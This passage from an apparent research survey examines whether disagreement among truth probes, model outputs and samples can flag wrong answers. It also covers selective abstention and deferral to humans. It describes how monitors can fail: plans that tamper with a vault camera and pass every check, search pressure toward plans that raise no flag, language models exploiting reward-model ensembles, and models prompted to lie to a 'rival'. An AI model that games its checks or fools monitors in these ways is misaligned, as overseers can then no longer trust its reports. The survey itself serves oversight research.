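Every one of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests. Two probes that fail different tests can still be useful together, because their disagreement will expose the error. But if all the candidates track whether an answer follows instructions, they will all label 7 + 6 = 11 as true when the model was told to give that answer. The eight probes differ mainly in their training data, so it seems sensible to choose candidates trained on different kinds of data and to check that they don't all fail the same test. A new probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained on elementary facts and on answers that break instructions passed all three tests.

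No choice of data or layer helps if the model itself is mistaken. Suppose nearly all of a model's training text repeats the same false claim. The human-belief feature will then support the claim, and the model-belief feature probably will too, since the model has no better information. The same problem arises in the vault if a theft leaves no trace in any sensor data, so that the predictor also represents the diamond as being there.

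Ideally, a model-belief feature would be near 0.5 where the model has no information. Canavan and colleagues tested this by mixing solutions to mathematics problems with political value judgements, which have no correct answer. All the methods without full supervision were about as confident on the value judgements as on the mathematics. Candidates can therefore agree confidently on a question even when the model has no information about it.

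### Errors that language models share

Researchers have measured shared errors between language models much more thoroughly than between probes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Sharing a developer raised this rate by about 7 points, as did sharing a base architecture. Two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions both missed, although neither company had announced a connection between them.

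On yes-no questions, two wrong answers are always the same, so the relevant measure is how often models are wrong together. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compare how often two models agree with how often they would agree if they erred independently:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

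For the two candidates with error rates of 5% and 20%, observed agreement is 81% and expected agreement is 77%, which gives $\kappa = 0.17$. (The paper uses the models' probabilities instead of verdicts.) Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar errors, even when comparing only models from different developers. Errors were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty probably explains little of the trend.

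The trend seems to have continued. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. To express this as a number of judges, Hossain and colleagues use

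$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Averaging three judges with a correlation of $\rho = 0.56$ reduces random error as much as averaging 1.4 independent judges. Five smaller open models, each prompted in two ways to give ten judges, had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. These figures don't show how often a unanimous verdict is right.

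Errors in forecasts are even more correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Correlated errors hurt a majority vote more than they hurt a rule that requires unanimity. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model was 90.5% accurate. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a system that answered only when all 15 agreed would have been wrong on at most 1.6% of all questions, although it would have abstained on many.

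All these figures compare whole models. Two probes on the same model share its weights as well as its training text, which should make their errors more alike. But one probe may track what people believe and another what the model predicts, and comparing two models' answers doesn't capture that difference. In these measurements, even models trained separately by different companies did not make independent errors, so there is little reason to expect independent errors from probes that differ only in their random starting points.

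### Reporters that see only part of the predictor

To avoid shared errors, some entrants in the contest on eliciting latent knowledge proposed giving each reporter a different random subset of the predictor's activations. They hoped that some subsets would contain the information a direct translator needs but not the information a human simulator needs, so that training on them could not produce a human simulator. A large enough collection of reporters would then include a few honest ones, which would disagree with the others on the night of the tampering.

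The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample in which the human simulator needs far fewer activations than the direct translator. Suppose a reporter can reconstruct the camera footage from any tenth of the activations, but needs at least half of them to work out where the diamond is. Any subset large enough for direct translation is then also large enough for human simulation. If simulation is also easier to learn, training produces a human simulator every time, and all the reporters agree that the diamond is on its pedestal, however many there are.

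Whether this happens depends on how the predictor stores information. Suppose instead that the translator needs 100 particular activations, the simulator needs ten others, and each subset keeps a random 90% of all activations. About 65% of the subsets that contain all 100 would lack at least one of the ten. But only about one subset in 38,000 would contain all 100, so the method would take a great deal of computation even under these more favorable assumptions. The Alignment Research Center also considered cleverer ways to pick the subsets, but expected them to fail on similar counterexamples.

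Linear probes are more limited than these reporters because a weighted sum of activations cannot compute what a person would conclude from camera footage. A linear probe can therefore act as a human simulator only if the model already computes a human-belief feature. If it does, that feature may be spread over so many activations that a probe can recover it from almost any subset of them.

### Choosing plans that raise no flag

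So far, the questions have come from outside the system. In the vault, the system itself searches through plans, and people may tell it to discard every plan on which the candidates disagree. The search then favours plans on which the candidates share an error.

Suppose all candidates miss the harm in one of every 1,000 harmful plans. If the system considers a single harmful plan, the chance that it gets through is 0.1%. If the system considers 1,000 and they get through independently, the chance that at least one does is 63%, and with 5,000 it is more than 99%. Whether the system then carries out that plan depends on what else is available, because harmless plans get through too. But if the system picks the plan with the most reassuring footage, a plan that tampers with the camera may well rank first, because tampering can make the footage show anything.

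Afrin and Shihab analyse the case in which a system generates $K$ answers and returns the one with the highest average score from a panel of judges. If $v$ measures the spread of the panel's average error, the score of the chosen answer exceeds its true quality by at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

on average, apart from any constant bias. Going from 10 answers to 10,000 only doubles this limit. That sounds reassuring, but the result assumes that large errors are about as rare as in a bell curve. Tampering with a camera is not a rare accident among ordinary plans. It is a type of plan, and once a search has found one example it can try variations. Afrin and Shihab extend the result to searches that learn from earlier scores, but only if errors stay equally rare given everything the search has already tried, and a search that has found a blind spot violates this condition.

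Reward models score a language model's answers during training. The language model can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes, so developers combine several reward models to prevent this. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that such ensembles help but don't solve the problem, because the language model finds answers that all the reward models overrate. Ensembles of separately pretrained reward models did better than ensembles whose members shared their pretraining and differed only in the final stage of training. Probes on a single model all share its pretraining, so they resemble the weaker kind of ensemble.

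The strength of this pressure depends on how the system uses flags. If a flag stops the search until someone has investigated, the system can't keep trying until a plan gets through. If the system keeps searching after a flag, people should at least see how many plans it rejected. An unflagged plan that came after 1,000 flagged ones deserves much less trust than one that passed on the first attempt. If developers train the model to avoid flags, the same pressure arises and affects the model's internal features as well as its plans.

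### Making candidates differ on purpose

One response is to search for candidates that differ, rather than accept whatever a search returns. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, do this with a method called DivDis, which trains one network with several output heads that each give their own answer. All heads must fit the labelled examples. On a second, unlabelled set, DivDis pushes the heads' answers towards statistical independence, so that one head's answer gives no information about another's. It doesn't reward disagreement itself, because a head that always contradicts another relies on the same feature.

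Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs of water birds and land birds. In the training set, every water bird was in front of water and every land bird in front of land, so the background predicted the label perfectly. The unlabelled set also contained birds in front of the wrong background. An ordinary ensemble of two networks was 34.8% accurate on the hardest combination of bird and background. Using a few labels to pick the better network raised this to 36.0%, so neither had learned to recognise the birds. DivDis, using 16 labels to choose between its two heads, was 82.4% accurate.

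The ordinary ensemble clearly shows shared error, which DivDis largely removed. But the 82.4% depends on choosing a head, which an abstaining system doesn't do. If one head recognises birds and the other recognises backgrounds, the system flags every bird in front of the wrong background. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, point out that two ideal DivDis heads disagree on half of the unlabelled examples in a balanced yes-no task. Eight fully independent heads would all agree on only one example in 128. This much disagreement is tolerable if the flagged examples get labelled, since a few labels can identify the right head, but without labels the system answers hardly anything.

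Diversity also doesn't guarantee that one of the candidates is right. Benoit and colleagues prove that for $n$ new examples there can be $2n-1$ hypotheses, no two of which agree on more than half of the examples, and none of which is more than 50% accurate. For two examples whose true answers are both "yes", the hypotheses "no, no", "yes, no" and "no, yes" meet these conditions. A unanimity rule would flag both examples and return no false answers. Smaller sets are riskier. Two features that are independent of each other and of the truth agree on half of the questions, and half of the answers they agree on are wrong.

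The outcome depends on choices that researchers cannot reliably make in advance. Benoit and colleagues found that accuracy fell by up to 30 points when the unlabelled data didn't suit the method, and by up to 20 points with the second-best choice of network and pretraining. Using more than two hypotheses brought no meaningful improvement. Canavan and colleagues built ensembles from many directions, which helped against some misleading features but not others.

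A candidate whose errors are nearly independent of the others' may also add little if it is often wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models. By a rough calculation from their average figures, a leading model alone is wrong about 8% of the time. A system that answers only when two leading models agree would answer 94% of questions and get 5.1% of those wrong. If it instead paired a leading model with a small one that is right 66% of the time, it would answer 65% of questions and get 5.5% of those wrong. The small model makes so many errors that it often happens to agree with the leading model's mistakes.

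## Experiments on whether disagreement marks wrong answers

When candidate features disagree on a yes-no question, at least one of them is wrong. Experiments can test whether the questions flagged for disagreement are the ones the system would otherwise have got wrong, and whether disagreement predicts those errors better than a single probe's confidence does.

### What a direct test needs

A direct test of this needs four things:

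1. Several truth probes on one model, which differ in training data, method or layer.
2. Questions with known answers, some of them unlike the questions in the probes' training data.
3. A disagreement score, such as the range, which the researchers fix before they look at the answers.
4. A comparison with the confidence of the best single probe.

The comparison matters because hard questions tend both to lower a probe's confidence and to make the candidates disagree. Suppose the best probe outputs 0.80 on two questions, while a second probe outputs 0.85 on one and 0.30 on the other. If, at the same confidence, the best probe is wrong more often when the second probe disagrees with it, then disagreement provides information that confidence doesn't.

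Researchers usually measure how well a score detects errors by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. To measure what disagreement adds, researchers can compare predictions of errors from confidence alone with predictions from confidence and disagreement together. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for a different signal. Its baseline combines the model's stated confidence, the model's verdict on its own answer, the answer's probability and an estimate from repeated sampling. Adding a probe raised the AUROC for correctness from 0.915 to 0.934, a small gain but clearly not due to chance.

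The prediction should also allow disagreement to count for more when confidence is high. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) does this for a related signal, how much a model's computation bends and doubles back from layer to layer. The same amount of bending is a stronger sign of error when the model's confidence is high.

A test also needs enough wrong answers. If 1,000 questions yield only 50, a measured AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of error of about 0.08 either way, which is larger than the gain from most additions to a good baseline.

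A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study that runs this whole test with truth or deception probes, though one may exist. The nearest experiments compare probes with each other, a probe with the model's output, or several sampled answers from one model. If two probes disagree, at least one of them misreads the activations. If a probe disagrees with the output, the model's answer doesn't match what the probe reads from its activations. Disagreement between samples shows only that the model's output varies, so comparing samples can't catch a mistake the model makes every time.

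### Probes against probes

The closest result comes from *The Truth Was Never Gone*, which uses a game designed by Dylan Jayabahu. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and tells it to report the bit correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. Jayabahu gave the open model Llama-3.1-8B this instruction in 15 wordings. Jayabahu fitted one probe on ally trials under a reference wording and kept it fixed, then fitted a new probe on the ally trials of each other wording.

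For one wording, both probes were right on every held-out ally trial, so labels from ally trials could not have distinguished them. On the rival trials, the fixed probe had an AUROC of 0.986 for the true bit, while the new probe had an AUROC of 0.080, which means it ranked the trials almost exactly backwards.

If these two probes were the surviving candidates, they would agree on the ally trials and, if their cut-offs carried over, contradict each other on most rival trials. The model answered about 80% of those rival trials falsely, so the flags would have marked a situation in which its output was mostly wrong. With another wording, the model lied just as often, but the new probe's AUROC was 0.998 and the two probes would rarely have disagreed. The rule would still work in that case, because both probes track the true bit and the system would return it. But the number of flags doesn't indicate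 how often a model lies. The experiment also compares the probes' overall scores, not their disagreement on single trials. Because the prompt states the bit, the probes may only be detecting a stored copy of it.

Other studies measure how much probes differ but not whether the differences coincide with errors. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) fitted deception probes to the open model Gemma-2-9B-IT with prompts about 16 kinds of deception, such as forgery, exaggeration and white lies. The probes' scores fell into five clusters. Within one cluster of six probes, correlations ranged from 0.84 to 0.97, so those six are closer to one candidate than to six. But two accurate probes would correlate simply because both are accurate, so it remains open whether splits between the clusters mark mistakes.

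*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained ten probes to detect toxic comments, each on a different set of 500 examples. The average cosine similarity between their directions was 0.25, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular directions. Probes with very different directions can still give nearly the same answers, so this low similarity does not establish the paper's conclusion that the probes are less likely to share failures. Testing that conclusion would require comparing the probes' mistakes.

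Disagreement may also indicate an unfamiliar type of question more than a wrong answer. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) describes earlier work in which probes for reasoning worked across similar datasets but failed when the type of reasoning changed. Candidates found on different tasks would then disagree on most questions of a new type, including easy ones. A direct test should therefore check whether disagreement predicts errors within each type of question as well as across all types.

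The eight published lie-detection probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested are probably the most convenient starting point. Their datasets set truth against obedience and likelihood, and candidate truth features should disagree in those cases. In a variant where truth conflicts with both at once, the new probe they trained reached an AUROC of 0.976, by far the best result. Comparing all nine probes item by item would be most of a direct test of whether disagreement marks wrong answers. The test would also need to score answers by whether they are true, because von Klinski and colleagues score them by whether they match the model's default belief.

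### What an Alice probe and a Bob probe would flag

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 datasets to produce 96 "quirky" models that make a known mistake on command. Each model learns to answer correctly if the prompt contains the name Alice and to follow a fixed wrong rule if it contains the name Bob. In the addition task, Bob's rule accepts a result only if it is the true sum with the first digit increased by one. The model should therefore label "23 + 45 = 68" true for Alice and false for Bob, and "23 + 45 = 78" false for Alice and true for Bob.

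Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on correct answers in Alice contexts and applied them in Bob contexts. If the probes had learned to predict the model's output, they would have given Bob's answers. In the middle layers, they mostly gave the correct ones. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. In a harder test, they trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions and applied them to Bob's hardest. The same method recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained on Bob's answers and 0.87 for one trained on correct answers in Alice contexts.

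The results behind this average vary widely. On a set of science questions, the best method recovered only 40%. CCS recovered 54% on average when it used Alice's easy questions, but 15% when it used all questions, including Bob's. This drop counts against CCS, whose appeal is that it can learn from questions without labels.

Probes trained on Bob's answers in Bob contexts showed the reverse pattern. In Alice contexts they did not follow the model's output, which suggests that they still tracked something like Bob's answers. Disagreement between an Alice probe and a Bob probe would then flag every statement on which Bob's rule differs from the truth, whichever name is in the prompt. It would flag both sums above, but not "23 + 45 = 61", which is false under both rules. If half of the prompts name Alice, the model would answer about half of the flagged questions correctly.

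So this pair would detect that Bob's rule gives the wrong answer to a question, but not that the model is following Bob's rule. In an abstaining system, the Bob probe corresponds to a human-belief feature. It would remain a candidate after being checked against the trusted labels only if all of them came from statements on which Alice and Bob agree.

A different pair of probes, one from a late layer and one from a middle layer, would flag the model's false outputs. Mallen and colleagues found that when the context changes, supervised probes in later layers sometimes follow the model's output, while those in the middle layers mostly don't. If both probes were trained on Alice contexts, they could then agree in Alice contexts and disagree in Bob contexts. The anomaly detector in the same paper uses the probe outputs from all layers, and it did well at separating Bob's hard questions from Alice's.

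Mallen and colleagues compared seven probing methods on these models and released the models and data, which would suit a direct test. Someone could train probes with all seven methods on statements where Alice's and Bob's answers agree, keep the probes that fit, and measure whether disagreement among them predicts errors on the remaining statements. Because Bob's rule is known, the test would also show how often all the kept probes learned it.

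### Probes against the model's output

Comparisons between probes and outputs go back further. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two models that are now mainly of historical interest. They asked each model yes-no questions directly and also trained a linear probe on its final layer with labelled answers. They distinguish three kinds of disagreement:

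- Confabulation: the output is confident and wrong, and the probe is unsure.
- Deception: the output is confidently wrong, and the probe is confidently right. The term implies nothing about intent here.
- Heterogeneity: the probe is more accurate on some questions and the output on others.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. BoolQ consists of general questions from web searches, SciQ of science exam questions, and CREAK of crowdsourced true and false claims. The last column gives results for a weighted average of the two probabilities, with the weight chosen on 500 separate questions.

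| Dataset and model | Output | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, GPT-2 XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | no gain |
| BoolQ, GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ, GPT-2 XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| SciQ, GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK, GPT-2 XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | no gain |
| CREAK, GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

Combining the output with the probe beat the probe alone in four of six cases, but the gain was large only on SciQ. The combination can beat the probe only if the output is sometimes right when the probe is wrong, so always trusting the probe would discard useful information.

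Most disagreements occurred when the probe or the output had low confidence. On BoolQ and SciQ, confident contradictions were rare, and when the two disagreed, the output was right almost as often as the probe. A flag reserved for confident contradictions would rarely have fired on those datasets. Only CREAK produced many cases of "deception", and the probe also made many errors there. But the models' direct answers on CREAK were no better than chance, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would change the results. The contradictions may reflect a poor question format more than knowledge the models withheld.

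The probes were also trained on many labelled examples, which gave them an advantage over the direct answers that has nothing to do with hidden knowledge. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on labelled questions, its direct answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ.

*Legible Failures* (2026) comes closer to a test of disagreement as an error detector. The prompts assign an obligation to each of several people or things, and the model has to recall which obligation belongs to which. With four to choose from, guessing succeeds 25% of the time. On trials where the model's answer was wrong, a probe on its activations still identified the right obligation 47% to 80% of the time. That makes the probe's confidence a poor error signal, since the probe is often confident and right when the output is wrong. The paper instead uses a signed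 score

$$c = \begin{cases} +\,\text{confidence of the probe} & \text{if probe and output agree} \\ -\,\text{confidence of the probe} & \text{if they disagree} \end{cases}$$

A probe that is 90% confident scores an output +0.9 if it agrees with the output and −0.9 if it contradicts it. In eight replications, this score separated right from wrong outputs with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.95 and outperformed the model's confidence in its output. This is good evidence that disagreement can add information beyond that confidence. However, the experiments used facts stated in the prompt, which a model can mix up but has certainly received, and the baseline was the model's confidence in its output rather than another probe's confidence.

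When a probe and a model's output disagree, neither is reliably more accurate. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) interrupted reasoning models partway, forced an immediate answer, and compared it with a probe's reading at the same point. With DeepSeek-R1 on general-knowledge questions, the forced answer was right more often than the probe early in the reasoning, and the difference shrank later. With GPT-OSS, the probe was right more often. A designer who wanted to choose between the two answers would need to check which source is more accurate for each model, but a system that abstains when they disagree doesn't need to know this.

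### Samples against samples

Sampling is the easiest way to get several answers. The model answers the same question a few times with some randomness, and the system accepts the answer if the samples agree. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, counted the wrong answers that this check misses. Kirin sampled four answers to each of a set of synthetic logic puzzles from Ouro-RLTT, a model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. Of the 1,855 answers that matched all the other usable answers to the same question, 36 (1.9%) were wrong. For comparison, 59 of 735 held-out answers (8%) in one set of these puzzles were wrong.

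Unanimous samples were therefore much more reliable than single answers, but the samples sometimes shared an error. The 36 mistakes may come from as few as nine questions, since one question can contribute four identical wrong answers. A probe applied to the activations before the model had stated an answer separated right from wrong unanimous answers with an AUROC of 0.69, so it has some information that the samples lack. Kirin added the probe to a baseline that already used the agreement between samples, the length and probability of each answer, and features of the question. This changed the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage by less than 0.001, which was too little to improve decisions.

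The same paper's main result on abstention doesn't involve disagreement. Kirin ranked 614 answers using a probe on the model's reasoning together with surface features such as length and word probabilities, then using the surface features alone. At 70% coverage (about 430 accepted answers), 92.6% were correct with the probe and 88.4% without it, or about 32 wrong answers instead of 50. The probe's input is the text up to the line that gives the final answer, which often already includes the conclusion, so the probe may be checking a finished answer more than predicting one.

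Tests of whether disagreement between truth probes marks wrong answers need to control for question difficulty, because hard questions both cause errors and split candidates. Kirin's work shows a similar problem with predicting correctness from activations. Early in the reasoning, activations raised the AUROC for correctness by 0.15 over word probabilities alone. Once the baseline included simple facts about each puzzle, such as the number of steps in its proof, the gain fell to 0.05, with a margin of error that includes zero. Question difficulty could therefore account for much of the original gain. Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle controls for difficulty, and the probe still scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs.

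Sampling fails most clearly at detecting confident mistakes. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined answers to which models gave a probability of at least 95%. More than 68% of the wrong ones persisted across ten samples. Agreement between samples separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B, which is close to chance. The entropy of the model's final-layer output, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next words, did better, with AUROCs of 0.686 and 0.732.

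Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared how well a hidden-state probe and output entropy distinguish kinds of error. They asked three models 4,000 factual questions and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. Each model gave its most probable answer and then five sampled ones. If none of the six was correct, they called the error "uncertain" when at most two samples repeated the first answer, and "confident" when at least four did. They set each signal's threshold so that about 10% of correct answers exceeded it. The last two columns show the percentage of uncertain errors each signal flagged minus the percentage of confident errors it flagged.

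| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Gap with entropy | Gap with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 180 | 259 | 56 | 28 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 123 | 83 | 39 | 32 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 328 | 576 | 47 | 21 |

Entropy separated the two kinds of error better in every model. It had an advantage, because the kinds are defined by how much the samples vary, and entropy measures that variation directly. The probe was better at telling whether any of the six answers was correct. This held for LLaMA and Gemma among wrong answers, and for all three models when "I don't know" answers were included. The two signals therefore complement each other, although neither measures disagreement between candidate truth features. Confident errors are more worrying for an abstaining system, because they outnumber uncertain ones in two of the three models, and a rule that accepts any answer repeated by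 four of five samples would accept all of them.

Whether probes beat sampling seems to depend on how closely the questions resemble the probes' training data. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probes did better than sampling-based detectors for three models on four benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, the hardest of the four, the probes' AUROC was 0.90 to 0.93. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) trained probes on one dataset and tested them on others, using models that read text in images. Agreement between samples generally worked better than the probes on the new datasets. Only a probe trained on the most varied dataset overtook it, by 1.8%. Sampling needs no training data, so it cannot overfit to a dataset as a probe can.

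Disagreement between separate models can predict errors much better than disagreement between samples from one model. *Wrong Together* (2026) used six language models to simulate how people would respond to questions. Disagreement between the models predicted which estimated differences between responses were invalid with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for the entropy of their combined responses. For five of the six models, the spread of the model's own samples was little better than chance, at 0.51 to 0.58, while disagreement between models reached 0.75 to 0.80 on the same estimates.

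Disagreement was less informative about absolute levels, where the AUROC was 0.16 lower. A bias that all the models share presumably shifts every level without making the models disagree, but cancels when one level is subtracted from another. Truth probes on one model have more in common than separate models do, so the 0.87 probably overstates how well disagreement would work for them. However, probes can read different features, unlike repeated samples.

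### Probes that can answer "neither"

All these comparisons treat every statement as either true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that a probe also needs a third answer for statements about which the model has no information. They tested 16 open models on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Some statements were true, some were false, and some were about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", so no model could have learned whether they were true.

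Their method trains three probes, one each for "true", "false" and "neither", and turns their scores into three probabilities. Conformal prediction, the technique behind thresholds with a fixed false-alarm rate, then gives a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A set with one label is a definite answer. If the set has several labels, the method can't narrow the answer to one, and if the set is empty, the statement is too unusual to classify.

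Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared this method with three ordinary true-or-false probes. For a fair comparison, they added the same conformal step to those probes and counted a result as "neither" unless the prediction set contained exactly one label. The ordinary probes still often classified the invented statements as true or false with high confidence. Two such candidates could easily agree about Staakess, and an abstaining system would return their answer without flagging it. The study compared each probe with the correct labels, not with the other probes, so the results don't show how often that would happen. A direct test should include questions of this kind, because agreement on them is always an error.

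The directions for "true" and "false" were also not exact opposites, so a low score for "true" need not mean "false". This is a problem for consistency checks, because a good probe should give a low probability to both the statement about Staakess and its negation. If it gives each 0.05, its CCS loss is 0.81, more than three times the 0.25 of a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. A search that relies on the negation test could therefore discard the candidates that best detect missing information. It would be safer to apply the test only to statements on which the model probably has information.

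If each candidate can output "true", "false" or "neither", a system can distinguish ignorance from conflict. If all candidates output "neither", it can report that the model has no information. If one outputs "true" and another "false", the evidence conflicts and the flag deserves more attention. If one outputs "true" and another "neither", the "neither" label still doesn't settle whether to flag the disagreement. The label does help with an ambiguity in ordinary probes, where an output of 0.5 can mean either that the model lacks information or that the probe can't read it.

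It is unclear how well this works outside experiments. Invented names look unusual, so a probe may learn to recognise unfamiliar words rather than gaps in the model's knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest testing on more natural cases, such as events after a model's training data ends. These would be harder because the names would be familiar and the model might have a plausible guess.

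## Handing flagged questions to people

When a flag leaves a question unanswered, the obvious next step is to ask a person. Two machine learning frameworks cover this step. In selective classification, a system withholds an answer that is too likely to be wrong. In learning to defer, it passes the question to a person when the person is more likely to be right. Both are hard to apply to truth probes, partly because labels are lacking and partly because one of the disagreeing candidates may already represent what the person would say.

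### Rejecting at a fixed cost

Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow set out in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), assigns a cost of 1 to a wrong answer and a smaller fixed cost $c$ to giving none. If $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that $y$ is the right answer to question $x$, the system's best answer is wrong with probability $1 - \max_y P(y \mid x)$. The system should reject the question when

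$$1 - \max_y P(y \mid x) > c$$

With $c = 0.2$, it answers only if it is at least 80% likely to be right.

Lowering $c$ makes the system answer fewer questions and get a smaller share of them wrong. A risk-coverage curve shows this tradeoff by plotting selective risk against coverage. To draw one, researchers rank the questions by the system's confidence in its answers and compute the error rate for the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. The table shows this calculation for five questions that a system answers correctly with probabilities 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.75 and 0.55.

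| Coverage | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk | 1.0% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 10.3% | 17.2% |

The middle column corresponds to a rejection cost of 0.2. If the probabilities are accurate, no other choice of questions to answer gives a lower risk at the same coverage, because swapping an answered question for a rejected one replaces a safer answer with a riskier one.

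Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied this to neural networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. Their method uses labelled examples to find a confidence cut-off for a trained network that keeps selective risk below a chosen target with high probability. On the ImageNet image collection, they guaranteed an error rate of 2% with 99.9% probability while answering almost 60% of cases. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's top five. The guarantee covers only new images from the same population as the labelled ones.

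For truth candidates, each threshold on the range gives one point on the risk-coverage curve. A rule that compares verdicts has no threshold, so it gives only one point. For the earlier pair with error rates of 5% and 20%, that point is at 81% coverage and 3.7% selective risk.

### Deferring to whoever is likelier to be right

Chow's rejection cost is the same for every question, regardless of who deals with the rejected ones. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) object to this in *Predict Responsibly*. The person who takes over is better at some questions than at others, and a system that ignores this will hand over the wrong ones. Let $m(x)$ be the person's answer. If all mistakes cost the same, the best policy, as Mozannar and Sontag (2020) show in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, is to defer when

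$$P(m(x) \text{ is right} \mid x) > \max_y P(y \mid x)$$

One method trains a classifier with "defer" as an additional output, on examples that record both the true answer and the person's answer. If the person's time has a price $d$, the designer subtracts it from the left side of the formula. If the person has the same error rate $e$ on every question, the formula reduces to Chow's rule with $c = e$.

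The two rules can give opposite advice. Suppose a hospital system reads two scans, with a rejection cost of 0.2.

| Scan | System is right | Doctor is right | Chow's rule | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A faint pattern that doctors rarely notice | 0.70 | 0.55 | reject | answer |
| 2. An implant distorts the image | 0.90 | 0.99 | answer | defer |

If the doctor reads whatever the system rejects, Chow's rule gives the right result for 72.5% of such scans on average, and learning to defer does so for 84.5%. A penalty of 0.1 for using the doctor's time would leave both scans with the system, because the doctor's accuracy of 0.99 minus 0.1 is just below the system's 0.90.

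Truth probes are supposed to help with cases like the first scan, where the machine has information that people lack. Chow's rule hands those cases to people anyway. Learning to defer would handle them correctly if someone could supply the probabilities it needs.

### Labels from the wrong questions

Both rules require an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. Researchers can make that estimate only from questions with trusted labels, which are questions that people can answer. A probe's accuracy on those questions may be a poor predictor of its accuracy on questions that no human can settle, and the same applies to the person's accuracy.

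Learning to defer also has its own way of failing, which occurs when the "true" answers in the training data come from the same people the system defers to, or from others with the same beliefs. The method compares the person's answer with these answers, so the person appears to be right every time. The system then defers whenever it is less than certain. If using the person's time carries a penalty $d$, the system defers whenever its own chance of error exceeds $d$, which is Chow's rule again.

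Methods that learn when to abstain have the same need for labels. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Abstain From Uninformative Data*, consider fields such as finance, where many cases are pure noise and no method could predict them. They train a selector, a second classifier that decides which of a predictor's answers to accept. During training, the selector pays a penalty of $\beta$ for accepting a wrong answer and 1 for rejecting a right one. For a predictor that is right with probability $q$, accepting costs $\beta(1-q)$ on average and rejecting costs $q$. The selector should therefore accept when

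$$q > \frac{\beta}{1+\beta}$$

or above 75% when $\beta = 3$. This is Chow's rule with $c = 1/(1+\beta)$. Nobody has to mark which cases are noise, which is the attraction of the method, but every training case needs a label so that the selector can learn where the predictor goes wrong.

If the predictor is a truth feature and the labels record what people believe, the labels mark the feature's correct answers as wrong wherever people are mistaken. To the extent that the selector can recognise these questions, it learns to abstain on them and to accept only answers that people agree with.

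### Training language models to abstain

Research on language models shows that even a modest change in the questions matters a lot. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* tested two approaches on the open model Qwen3-14B, using the scoring rule described earlier, which penalizes mistakes more heavily as the threshold $\tau$ rises.

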